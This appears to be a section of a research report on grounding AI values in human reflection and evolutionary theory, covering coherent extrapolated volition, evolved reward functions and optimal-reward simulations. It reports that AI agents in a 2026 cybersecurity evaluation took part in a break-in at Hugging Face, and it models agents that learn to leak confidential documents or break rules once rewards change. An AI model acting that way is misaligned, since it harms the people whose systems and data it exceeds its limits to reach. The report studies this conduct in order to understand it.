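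He might begin to give it up when he sees a shivering child and wants to help her before he knows where she comes from. When he learns that she is from the other village, he asks himself why that should matter. If living across the river justified turning her away, the other village could turn away his own daughter for the same reason, and he would be furious. He also remembers that the other villagers, whom he had thought of as thieves, have traded honestly with him for years. He gives out the blankets according to need. He still puts his own daughter to bed first that night, and he does not mind if every other parent does the same.

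The man changed his mind using only sympathy, anger at the thought of unfair treatment, a dislike of contradicting himself, and memory, all of which are part of human nature. Selection probably helped shape all of these, as it did his preference for his own village. He remained partial to his daughter after examining that attachment in the same way.

Another man in his position might decide that each village should look after its own, and that he would have no complaint if the other village turned his daughter away. That would also be consistent. Both men have to change something to be consistent, but the need for consistency doesn't determine what they change.

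*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an example of the same difficulty. Many people think it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is acceptable to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. They have to give up at least one of these beliefs. Carlsmith's character gives up the third, while someone else might give up the second and start giving to charity.

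Saying that people should follow the desires they approve of does not obviously help. Carlsmith describes a woman who wants a colleague to fail and wishes she did not. Most people would side with her wish not to want it. But both are desires, and it takes an argument to show why a desire about another desire should override it.

Constructivism holds that a person's own attitudes settle what is valuable for them. This also has the uncomfortable consequence that someone who was thoroughly cruel, well informed and consistent would be making no mistake about value. Carlsmith, who has some sympathy with such theories, accepts that they imply this in some cases. We could still condemn such a person and try to stop them, but we would be acting on our own values.

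### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should carry out this kind of reflection for everyone. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes they would share.

In the simplest case, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred asked without helping him.

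Yudkowsky's harder case is about Fred's character. Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve and says he is doing it to stop Steve from hurting people. In the hypothetical, an AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he is really acting out of hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense.

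Yudkowsky's proposal starts from human motives, but he did not want an AI to preserve the morality of 2004 forever, because later generations may be as shocked by some ordinary modern practice as people now are by slavery. Some people think humans are too nasty to be the starting point. He replies that they must be comparing humanity with something better, and that a human mind came up with that ideal, so the AI can look for it there. He says the AI should aim for what he calls the "humane", meaning what people, being human, wish they were.

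Extrapolation might not give a clear answer. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where nobody can predict what a person would come to want, and "muddle" for cases where a person's wishes conflict, such as someone who would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. He wanted the AI to be cautious in such cases, and to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate at all, he wanted the AI to stop noticeably and harmlessly.

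Yudkowsky admits that even a clear answer might be a bad one, because 80 per cent of people might turn out to be selfish and vote to exclude the rest. He would not prevent this by writing a list of rights into the AI, since he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. At most, he would allow a final human judge who could look at the result and switch the system off.

Yudkowsky says in the essay that he had confused a procedure for finding out what people want with a description of a pleasant world to live in, and that some of his rules about agreement belonged only to the description. This is a narrower claim than the one critics sometimes mention, that he called the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had written it.

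A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, explains what the AI should do where people's extrapolated wishes differ. If nearly everyone would want not to be killed by a machine, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and not intervene over toppings. If people seemed to agree on nothing, the designers should suspect that their method of extrapolation is flawed. Arbital also warns that the scheme is much too complicated for the first advanced AI.

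Much depends on how the AI combines people's wishes. One suggestion, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to let representatives of different views bargain, on the understanding that if they fail to agree, one of them chosen at random gets to decide everything. In a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If bargaining fails, an ordinary person can expect at best

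0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is worse than getting nothing. The cruel 1 per cent could therefore demand all the world's resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the random choice as a basis for bargaining.

### Whether reflection would converge

Fred already wants the diamond, so we can easily say what he would want if he knew where it was. Most people don't have such a definite goal behind their wishes. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines that compute something the present Carlsmith could never understand. It isn't happiness, and it probably isn't even conscious. Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, but the being tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. He has no obvious way to tell whether the being has seen something important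 or has lost touch with what he cares about.

The values a person reaches through reflection may also depend on how they reflect. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist would come to think egoism was right if they read it, but not otherwise. Whoever designs the process of reflection must decide whether it includes reading the novel.

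In another of his examples, people who spend time in a machine that induces bliss come to regard the experience as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. They may have discovered how good the experience is, or they may have become addicted. If the evolved reward function were the standard for values, this would be a discovery. Anyone who thinks it might be an addiction is already using another standard.

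People also cannot choose a process by asking whether their idealised selves would approve of it, because someone who has been thoroughly brainwashed may well approve of the brainwashing afterwards.

Carlsmith allows that different processes might lead to similar, or at least overlapping, values. For example, few versions of him would want the universe to contain as much helium as possible. But he does not think an idealised self can have the authority that a realist gives to moral truth. People have to decide for themselves how far to defer to their idealised selves. Nobody can carry out the extrapolation, so whether human values would converge is still unknown.

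### Defining human values through evolutionary psychology

In *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology*, the AI alignment writer Roger Dearnaley proposes replacing this uncertain process with a scientific definition. He imagines that people have built AIs that already want to learn human values and ask what "human values" means. He would tell them that human values are the evolved adaptations that determine which outcomes people prefer.

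Some of these adaptations serve the individual, such as wanting all the money in every bank vault, while others help people live together, such as the sense that most of that money belongs to somebody else. Dearnaley also lists simpler tastes, such as liking flowers and temperatures of around 75°F (24°C). On the question of whose interests an AI should serve, he argues that social animals' sense of fairness covers every member of the group, and that in a world connected by trade the group is all of humanity and, to some extent, dogs and cats.

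He offers his definition as a guide to what an AI should investigate. He does not claim that evolutionary psychology can supply a list of values yet. The field is immature, and many of its explanations are plausible but untested.

Dearnaley also thinks that evolved moral intuitions give only a partial ordering of outcomes, meaning that they rank some pairs and are silent about others. For example, they rank human extinction below both a society that puts individual freedom first and one that puts the group first, but they may not rank the two societies. A utility function, which gives every outcome a number, is compatible with the intuitions if it never contradicts a ranking that they do make:

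| Outcome | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom first | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Group first | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Functions 1 and 2 are both compatible with evolved intuitions, but Function 3 is not. AIs that followed Function 1 would build a very different society from AIs that followed Function 2, so even a complete science of evolved intuitions would leave people with large choices to make. Dearnaley accepts this and expects societies to choose differently according to their circumstances.

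One attraction of the proposal is that it explains why human motives can go wrong. They evolved mostly among hunter-gatherers in Africa, so they may work badly in a modern city, as the love of sugar does. Dearnaley expects the AIs to ask whether they should respect this taste, respect the tastes people would have if they had fully evolved for modern life, or just invent better weight-loss drugs.

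Dearnaley acknowledges that evolutionary psychology does not answer that question. He falls back on something close to coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AIs would discuss with people what those people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were also "more evolved". When a commenter suggested that this made his proposal a continuation of Yudkowsky's rather than an alternative, he largely agreed.

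The words "more evolved" bring back the problem that reflection was supposed to solve. In a world with reliable contraception, selection would probably favour people with a stronger wish for children. A woman who has chosen not to have children might therefore want them if she were more evolved, but that gives her no reason to think she has chosen badly. It makes more sense to call the love of sugar a mistake, because most people who love sugar also want to stay healthy. It is a mistake by their own values, and the theory of evolution only explains how it came about.

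### Tribalism

One commenter on the proposal objects that human values conflict within and between people, and that they are unsafe to copy because they include ambition and the desire to dominate. Dearnaley replies that he means only the values that the great majority share, and that his definition does not cover the rest. He also agrees that an AI should not have all human motives. In this report's terms, he wants to use evolved values as a target and not as a template. For instance, an AI should support people's wish not to be killed without having a similar wish of its own.

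The commenter then argues that evolved morality is tribal. Concern for all of humanity, the commenter says, is recent and unusual, and seems obvious only to people from a few modern societies, so an AI that took its values from evolutionary psychology would probably learn to favour one tribe over others. Dearnaley concedes that early humans were tribal. But he says that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances, caring only about a small group has become maladaptive, so intelligent people should count the whole species as their tribe. The commenter answers that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other now.

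Dearnaley's reply works better as an argument from people's interests than as a finding about what evolved. Loyalty to a nation may well still help the people who feel it, as long as no nuclear war happens, so it isn't clear that tribalism is biologically maladaptive. Nearly everyone has reason to avoid such a war, but a person could want to avoid it while caring nothing for foreigners. Getting from there to equal concern for everyone takes the sort of reflection that changed the mind of the man with the blankets.

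### The claim that AIs are tools

Dearnaley also argues that treating an AI as a being whose welfare matters is a category error. Biologists sometimes regard a beaver's dam as part of the beaver's "extended phenotype", because selection shapes dam-building for the beaver's benefit, and Dearnaley puts AIs in the same category. On his account, moral concern for others evolved because it let animals cooperate with other evolved creatures that had interests of their own, whereas people build AIs and can give them whatever goals they like. He would apply the same reasoning to an AI that really could suffer. But he would give moral weight to a human mind copied into a computer, or to machines that had evolved in the physical world, because their motives would be products of evolution.

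He knows that this sounds exploitative. He compares an aligned AI to the cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that wants to be eaten and says so. An AI that cared only about people would refuse rights if offered them. He also thinks that granting rights to an AI not yet fully aligned could give it enough power to wipe out humanity.

That danger is a serious reason for caution, whether or not moral concern evolved for cooperation. The category error is harder to establish. Dearnaley says he is offering practical advice, not a moral principle, but the advice assumes that people should extend their concern only where it would have been adaptive. Many people care about suffering wherever it occurs, including in animals that will never cooperate with them. By his own definition, that sympathy is a human value if most people share it. An AI learning human values would have to take it into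 account, even when the AI itself was suffering.

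## Evolutionary models of the rewards that selection favours

Economists and biologists have used mathematical models to study why people have the motives they do rather than others. They assume that selection favours whatever design leaves the most descendants, make some assumption about what an animal can know, feel or detect, and then work out which design would do best. The results show what selection would favour if the assumptions held, but only observation can show whether such a design evolved. A motive that leaves more descendants also need not be good for the animal that has it, and several of these models give reasons to expect that it often isn't.

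### Why people want food and not only children

Selection favours reproduction, but offspring are not the only thing people want. A rational animal that wanted only offspring would treat food as people treat money, as a means to something else. People enjoy food for its own sake, and they often give up the chance of more children for other things they want. During the demographic transition, for example, birth rates fell while incomes rose.

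Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explain this by the different information available to evolution and to the individual. Over a very long history, ancestors who liked fatty food did better than those who did not, and it would be wasteful for each person to rediscover that food is useful. But a hunter cannot inherit knowledge of where the prey is today. Rayo and Robson compare evolution to an employer who can choose an employee's tastes but cannot pass on any facts. The employer is a metaphor for trial and error over many generations.

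They consider two other designs. In the first, people would be born knowing everything their ancestors' history had established, and a wish for offspring would be enough. But nobody is born knowing that children's health depends partly on whether their parents' immune systems are compatible. Instead, mates with compatible immune systems appear to smell good. In the second, people would inherit a fixed response to every possible situation, but the list would be immense, and an animal that can draw its own conclusions would probably do better. That leaves inherited tastes combined with the intelligence to act on local information.

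A simple case shows how the combination works. Suppose an animal has to decide how much fat to put on before winter, and its fitness falls with the square of its distance from the best amount. Ancestral experience points to an amount s, and the animal's own observations point to t. The best estimate from both is

x* = λs + (1 − λ)t,

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how precise the ancestral information is relative to the animal's own. The animal has no access to s as a fact. Rayo and Robson prove that it will still choose x* if it maximises

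U = fitness − [λ/(1 − λ)] × (x − s)².

The second term works like a taste for amounts near s. If s is 10, t is 20 and λ is 0.75, an animal that cared only about offspring would rely on its own observations and choose 20. An animal with the added taste would choose 12.5 and, on average, leave more descendants than the first.

The formula also implies that inherited feelings should be strongest where ancestral information is most reliable. In an anecdote from Rayo and Robson, hikers crossing Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although they cross so many rivers that these are the greater danger overall. A strong inherited fear of large carnivores does little harm, because there is rarely a good reason to approach one. But people often have good reasons to cross a river, so it makes sense to leave that decision to the hiker, who can see the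 river.

This argument supports the weaker claim that rewards are evidence about what is useful, because they carry information that the individual lacks. That information can go out of date. Rayo and Robson say that the mechanism may no longer serve reproduction in modern conditions, especially since contraception. The information can also become redundant. If a person in the example reads about the ancestral evidence and correctly works out that 12.5 is best, maximising U now leads them to choose about 10.6. Their inherited taste already reflects the same evidence and still pulls the choice towards 10, so the evidence is counted twice.

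### Why satisfaction fades

Rewards also have to help an animal tell a good option from a slightly better one. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) models happiness as a measuring instrument for ranking possible actions. The instrument's range is limited, because a brain can produce only so much pleasure or misery. Its precision is also limited, so a person cannot rank two options if the difference in expected happiness is too small.

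Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 1 and she cannot detect differences below 0.01. If the scale covers every harvest from 0 to 1,000 pieces of fruit evenly, a tree that yields 100 makes her only 0.005 happier than one that yields 95, and she may pick the wrong one. If the same range of happiness covers only harvests from 90 to 110, the difference is 0.25 and she can easily tell which tree is better. But next season the trees may yield 300, and then she needs a different scale. Rayo and Becker compare this adjustment to the way the pupil of an eye opens in the dark.

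In a 2005 draft of the paper, they derive the best scale, which gives full happiness if the harvest reaches a reference point and none if it falls short. The reference point is the harvest the forager could expect from her best choice. If extreme emotions are themselves a burden on the body, the best scale becomes a smoother curve, which can still be steepest around the reference point.

When good conditions tend to persist, last season's harvest is the best guide to what is possible now, so happiness should depend on improvement. When neighbours share the same weather, their harvests show how much of a forager's result was due to the weather, so happiness should also depend on comparison with them. In one of Rayo and Becker's examples where both apply, the reference point is a person's own last harvest plus the rise in the neighbours' average. If a forager gathered 100 last season and her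 neighbours' average has since risen from 80 to 95, her reference point is 115. She will be disappointed with 110, even though it is more than she gathered last season. On this account, a neighbour who has always been richer should trouble her less than one who has just overtaken her.

In the model, people come to make the best choice available, so their happiness in a given season depends only on luck. Their expected happiness is the same every season, however much they gathered before. A forager who stayed delighted after one good year would have little room to feel happier, so she could no longer tell good choices from better ones. Selection would therefore work against lasting satisfaction, even though she might much prefer it.

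Rayo and Becker set out to explain habituation and envy, which psychologists had already documented, so reproducing them does not independently test the model. The prediction about neighbours' past success is more distinctive. Rayo and Becker apply the theory only to adaptations that people still have from the ancestral environment. Researchers have since also studied habituation in simulated learning agents.

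If happiness works this way, it is a poor measure of how well someone's life is going, because people with plenty and people with little could be equally happy on average. It would also be an awkward target for an AI. Rayo and Becker note that a tax policy that made incomes rise over people's lives might make them happier if the reference point simply follows past income, but not if people adjust their expectations to the policy. Similarly, an AI that maximised happiness might withhold something a person needed in order to supply it later.

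### Why alarms are usually false

Selection has also given animals unpleasant states, such as fear and pain, that they are motivated to end. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why these states so often occur when nothing is wrong. Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away costs 100 calories. Staying costs nothing if there is no lion and the equivalent of 10,000 calories if there is one. If running gives complete protection, the animal does best on average by running whenever

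chance of a lion > cost of running / cost of an attack = 100/10,000 = 1 per cent.

When a noise is just loud enough to indicate a 1 per cent chance of a lion, 99 of every 100 escapes are unnecessary. The 100 escapes together use 10,000 calories, the same as the loss from the one attack they prevent, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is higher. Nesse gives a fuller treatment in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, where an escape uses 300 kilocalories and an attack is equivalent to losing 300,000, which lowers the threshold to one in a thousand.

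Nesse's short account gives 99 per cent as the share of all responses that are false alarms, but that figure holds only for noises right at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to mean a lion. The overall share depends on how common danger is and how clearly the cues distinguish it from harmless events. The fuller treatment works through four cases, in which the strength of cues follows one bell curve for harmless events and another, with a higher average, for dangers:

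| Cost of harm relative to response | Share of cues that come from danger | Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Share of responses that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 50% | 2 | 37% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 2 | 89% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 4 | 65% |

In the first case, the best threshold catches 98.6 per cent of dangers but also triggers a response to 57.9 per cent of harmless cues. Nesse could find no data on how strong such cues are in nature, so the figures show that most alarms can be false in a well-designed system, but not how many actually are. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls that at first he could not believe the calculations, and he calls the result "normal and optimal, albeit terribly distressing".

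Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, apply the principle to pain. Doctors can often give painkillers safely, which suggests that much pain is unnecessary when it occurs. But people born unable to feel pain accumulate damage to their skin and joints, partly because they do not make the small movements that relieve pressure, and they die early. Anxiety seems useful in a similar way. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites evidence that people with unusually little anxiety survive less well over the long term than people in the middle of the range, partly because they have more accidents.

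Nesse and Schulkin think that chronic pain may also result from a mechanism that makes the body more sensitive after an injury. The extra sensitivity protects damaged tissue while it heals, but each episode of pain can make the next more likely, and the pain may escalate out of control. Panic can escalate in the same way. After a false alarm, people may react as if they had met a predator, and their threshold for another panic attack falls.

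Nesse's formula counts only losses of fitness, so the misery of a panic attack matters only if it reduces the number of descendants. But suppose the person having the attack would willingly give up 900 calories to avoid the experience. Adding these to the 100 calories she spends on running raises her threshold from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. By her own values, a nervous system with the best threshold for fitness is much too sensitive. Nesse also warns doctors not to withhold treatment just because they believe that defences are generally useful. He does advise care where blocking a defence could be dangerous, as when suppressing a cough after surgery leads to pneumonia.

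### When what is best for a lineage is worse for its members

Fear causes false alarms, but it also gives an animal some protection. By contrast, *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) describes behaviour that selection can favour even though it lowers an individual's chance of success.

*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* illustrates its theory with animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In sunny weather the plateau is too hot and dry, and only valley nests produce young. In rainy weather the valley floods, and only plateau nests produce young. Suppose that 80 per cent of generations are sunny, every successful animal leaves two offspring, and offspring inherit their parent's way of choosing.

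An animal that always nests in the valley has an 80 per cent chance of success, which is the best it can do. But if every member of a lineage does this, the first rainy generation wipes the lineage out. If a share f of the lineage nests in the valley, its numbers multiply by 2f in a sunny generation and by 2(1 − f) in a rainy one. Long-run growth depends on the product of these factors, and so on the average of their logarithms:

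log 2 + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f).

The slope of this expression is 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f), which is zero when f = 0.8. The lineage therefore grows fastest if 80 per cent of its members nest in the valley and 20 per cent on the plateau. A member that chooses at random in these proportions succeeds with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The difference is large even over ten generations, if eight are sunny and two are rainy:

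| Share nesting in the valley | Average member's chance of success | Final size of lineage (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 62% | 5.3 |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 74% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

Matching choices to the frequency of success in this way is called probability matching. Selection favours it because all the animals face the same weather. If each nest's weather were independent, some valley nests would succeed in every generation, and a lineage that always chose the valley would grow fastest. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, calculate that if the animals face the same conditions only half the time, the best share of valley choices is 88 per cent.

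The mixture works like insurance for the lineage, but most of the animals that provide it get nothing back. If an inherited taste draws an animal to the plateau, its young will die four times out of five, so following the taste is bad for the animal even though the taste helps the lineage survive.

In experiments where one of two options pays off more often, people often match probabilities, choosing each option about as often as it pays, although they would win more by always choosing the better one. This fits the theory but does not confirm it. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, point out that many other species stick with the better option. They try to explain both behaviours with simulated animals that evolve to predict repeating sequences. *Probability matching is not the default decision making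 strategy* discusses another explanation, that people match because they are looking for a pattern in a random sequence, and cites evidence that people who match when there is no pattern do better when there is one. On that account, matching is a side effect of a useful habit rather than a way to insure a lineage against bad weather.

### Applying the model to AI agents

Developers can run many copies of an AI agent, keep those whose actions earn a reward and discard the rest. Brennan, Lo and Zhao use the mathematics of the nesting example to study what this kind of selection would favour. They begin with an incident from the summer of 2026, when about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation measured the agents' success by whether they had captured a hidden piece of text. Brennan and colleagues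 do not claim to know how the agents came to behave this way, but ask what happens when an environment rewards only finished tasks.

In their model, an agent must sometimes choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, when someone asks an assistant to share a document that may be confidential, sending it completes the task and withholding it follows the rule. In each kind of situation, people reward sending with some frequency, and only copies of the agent that take the rewarded action survive to be copied again. As with the nests, the lineage grows fastest if the share of copies that send the document matches that frequency. Where people never reward sending, the best share is zero.

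Brennan and colleagues compare three policies, one of which is a task-only agent that always sends the document. This agent does best in a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, but among people its lineage dies out the first time they reward withholding the document.

The second policy gives fixed weights to the urgency of the task and the sensitivity of the document, and sends the document with a probability that depends on the weighted difference. If urgency has any weight, a sufficiently urgent request will make the agent almost certain to send a document that people would never want it to share. If urgency has no weight, the agent sends the document at most half the time, even when people nearly always want it to.

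The third policy learns from experience. After n encounters with a situation, k of which rewarded sending, the simplest version sends with probability

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

After 100 encounters in which people never rewarded sending, this is about 1 per cent, and greater urgency does not raise it. When people give the rewards, Brennan and colleagues call the process socialization.

They compare the policies in a simulated environment with 144 equally likely situations, in 60 of which people never reward the task. A task-only lineage lasts 1.6 generations on average. A lineage with the best possible fixed weights survives but grows more slowly than the ideal lineage, and after 100 generations it is less than a thousandth of the ideal size. The learning agent does badly at first because it has to encounter each situation several times. It overtakes the fixed weights after about 1,260 generations,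 and after 20,000 its shortfall in growth is about a fifteenth of the shortfall with fixed weights.

What an agent has learned from people can also wear off. Suppose it has had 100 encounters that rewarded withholding and then enters a sandbox that always rewards sending. It takes 100 sandbox encounters before half of its copies break the rule, but an inspector who checks one copy at each encounter will probably see a violation within 12 encounters. If the agent instead gives each new experience a fixed weight of 10 per cent, so that older ones fade, most copies will break the rule after seven sandbox encounters, however long their earlier training lasted.

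Developers could prevent violations by making a forbidden action impossible. This design is best if people never reward the action. If they reward it 5 per cent of the time, a lineage with the prohibition dies out after 20 encounters on average. An agent that can still learn might recover from the designer's mistake, but it might also break a rule that should have been absolute.

### Results from small neural networks

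Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks in the same environment to see whether the results extend beyond agents that keep exact counts. Some learned to predict which action people would reward. Others learned to repeat actions that had earned rewards, using REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. Some networks trained only on the latest observation, while others also replayed their whole history.

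Only the network that predicted rewards and replayed its history came close to matching human choices. In the sandbox, it broke absolute rules 12 per cent of the time after about 21 encounters per situation, while prediction networks without replay broke them more than 97 per cent of the time after only 3.5. The REINFORCE networks moved towards always taking whichever action people rewarded more often, which is best for a single copy but dangerous for a lineage.

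Growth and good conduct are different standards. The REINFORCE network with replay scored badly on growth but kept to the absolute rules throughout the sandbox, so someone who mainly wanted an agent to follow rules might prefer it to the network that matched human choices. However, which network did better on conduct depended on the test. The REINFORCE network was less reliable on tasks more urgent than any in its training. At the highest urgency tested, it broke a rule with probability 0.69, compared with 0.09 for the prediction network with replay.

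Brennan and colleagues leave open whether language models behave like these small networks, and they propose an experiment to find out. Their main result also depends on all copies facing the same outcome and on unrewarded copies leaving no successors. If copies that refuse a task can sometimes survive, always following the rule may be best, even where people occasionally reward breaking it.

How often people give rewards also depends on their judgements. If customers reward an assistant for leaking other people's documents, the learning agent will learn to leak them. Brennan and colleagues accept that a badly designed environment can teach bad conduct as effectively as a good one teaches good conduct. The agents in the model also do not manipulate the people who judge them, and they have only two actions, so an assistant unsure whether to send a document cannot ask.

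## Simulations that search for the best reward function

Algebra can show which design natural selection favours when an animal only has to choose between two nesting sites. Working out what an animal should find rewarding is much harder if it has to learn its way around a territory, because the answer depends on everything it might do while it learns. Researchers therefore use simulations, in which they give a learning program one reward function after another, run it for a short simulated lifetime with each, and measure whatever they have chosen to treat as fitness.

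Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function, r*, as

r* = argmax E[F(h)], where r is in R, M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩.

A is the agent, including its senses and its method of learning, and R is the set of reward functions it could have. P gives the probability of each environment M. In the last term, h is the history of agent A living in environment M with reward function r. F(h) is the fitness of that history, E is the average over many environments and lives, and argmax picks the r with the highest average fitness.

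The agent never receives F and learns only from r. One candidate in R is a "fitness-based" reward function, which rewards exactly what counts as fitness, so the optimal reward function in R cannot do worse than this one on average. The simulations test whether another function can do better.

### Rewarding an agent for opening boxes

In one of their experiments, the agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid that walls divide into four connected rooms. Two of the grid's four corners contain a box. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens a box, it is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat at once or the food escapes. The open box then has a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats. The boxes stay in the same corners throughout a life but may be in different corners in the next one, so each agent has to learn where they are.

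Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the boxes. In one version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, like an extreme form of a childhood spent playing. These were the best reward functions they found:

| Situation | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
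|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Opening a box does not in itself increase fitness, but when food was always available, the best reward function gave the agent 0.1 or 0.2 for opening one. When food came late, a half-open box scored −0.01. This still encouraged the agent to open boxes, because every other hungry state scored −0.05. The agent spent the first half of its life running between empty boxes and opening them, so it had already learned how to reach and open them when the food arrived.

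When food was available throughout, the best fitness-based reward function gave 0.7 for eating and −0.005 for everything else. An agent with this function mostly waited near one box until it closed, which took ten steps on average. The agent with the best function overall ate more, because walking to the other box takes fewer steps than waiting.

Under some other reward functions, the agent kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat. The size of a reward also mattered in an earlier experiment in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it worked well. Some functions rewarded drinking so much that the agent was rarely thirsty but ate too little.

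Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates rewards for useful things, such as food, from rewards for activities that seem to be done for their own sake, such as play. Sex is more closely connected with reproductive success than play is, but both only predict it.

The experiments show that selection could favour a built-in reward for play, and how that reward would help the agent. They are weaker evidence that play evolved this way, because Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on the state of the boxes so that it could encourage playing with them, and chose how quickly the boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile. The agent lives alone, so the results cannot show whether sympathy or a wish for approval would be a good reward.

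### Making up for an agent's weaknesses

Rewards can also compensate for what an agent cannot perceive or work out. In another of Singh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated bird lives on a 3 by 3 grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, but the bird cannot see it without going there. The bird plans its route with a model learned from experience, and the model does not account for the corridors the bird has just checked.

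A bird that got a reward only for eating ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. Its model wrongly predicted food where it had found food before, and it got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward function was

0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term is 0.5 if c is 2, before weighting, and 0.99 if c is 100, so it rewards the bird for doing something it has not done recently. With this function the bird ate about 409 worms. Its model was no better at predicting where the worms were, but it kept checking all the corridors.

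In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked whether an artificial agent should have the same goals as its designer. They added a bird that could remember which corridors it had checked. The curiosity reward made up for most of the forgetful bird's lack of memory. In longer runs, the forgetful bird with this reward ate a worm about every 13 steps, compared with every 9 for the bird with memory and every 167 for the random one.

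They also tested birds that could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The reward function made no difference to a bird that could not plan at all, because it moved at random. Once a bird could plan at least eight steps ahead, no reward function was better than a reward for eating, because the bird could always see how to reach the worm. For birds between these extremes, the curiosity reward helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

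Sorg and colleagues found that in a different world, the best reward included a penalty for being where the bird's model made bad predictions. The shortest way to the food led through a dark room two squares long, where the bird could not tell which square it was in. With a reward only for eating, the bird kept going in and out on the same side because it expected to sometimes come out on the other. With the added penalty, it walked around the room and ate more than six times as often.

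### What an AI designer could take from this

These results give some support to people who want to build human-like drives into AI. A designer who wants an agent to find worms may get many more by also giving it a well-chosen extra reward than by rewarding it only for finding worms.

A reward function is optimal only for a particular agent, set of environments and measure of fitness. In human evolution, the agent was a human ancestor with a certain kind of brain, the environments were the places where those ancestors lived, and the measure was reproductive success. A company that builds a coding assistant trains a different kind of agent on different tasks and measures success by the quality of the software, so the best rewards in one case may be bad in the other.

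Some rewards may carry over anyway. Sorg and colleagues took the reward function that worked best in the dark-room world and tried it in a world where a large fan blew the bird away from the worm. It did almost as well as a function chosen for that world. Curiosity seems more likely to be useful to an AI than a taste for sugar, since many kinds of learner have something to find out, but a designer would still have to test curiosity on the specific system.

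The benefit of extra rewards also depends on how limited the agent is. Singh and colleagues accept that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough for an agent with a good learning method and a long enough life in a stable world. The case for giving an AI extra rewards should therefore weaken as it becomes more capable, although any practical system will have some limits.

A more basic problem is that designers can score a simulated life by counting worms, but they have no formula for scoring how well an AI does everything people want. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) made the search faster by adjusting the reward function after each life in the direction they calculated would increase fitness. In the food and water world, their method took minutes to find a function almost as good as the one from the exhaustive search, but it still needs a fitness score.

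Sutton and Barto advise designers to use rewards to tell an agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues think this is still good advice for anyone who would choose extra rewards by intuition, because their own successful extra rewards came from an extensive search. Evolved rewards also came from a long search, but natural selection never tested them on the AI that a designer might copy them into.

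### Habituation and comparison

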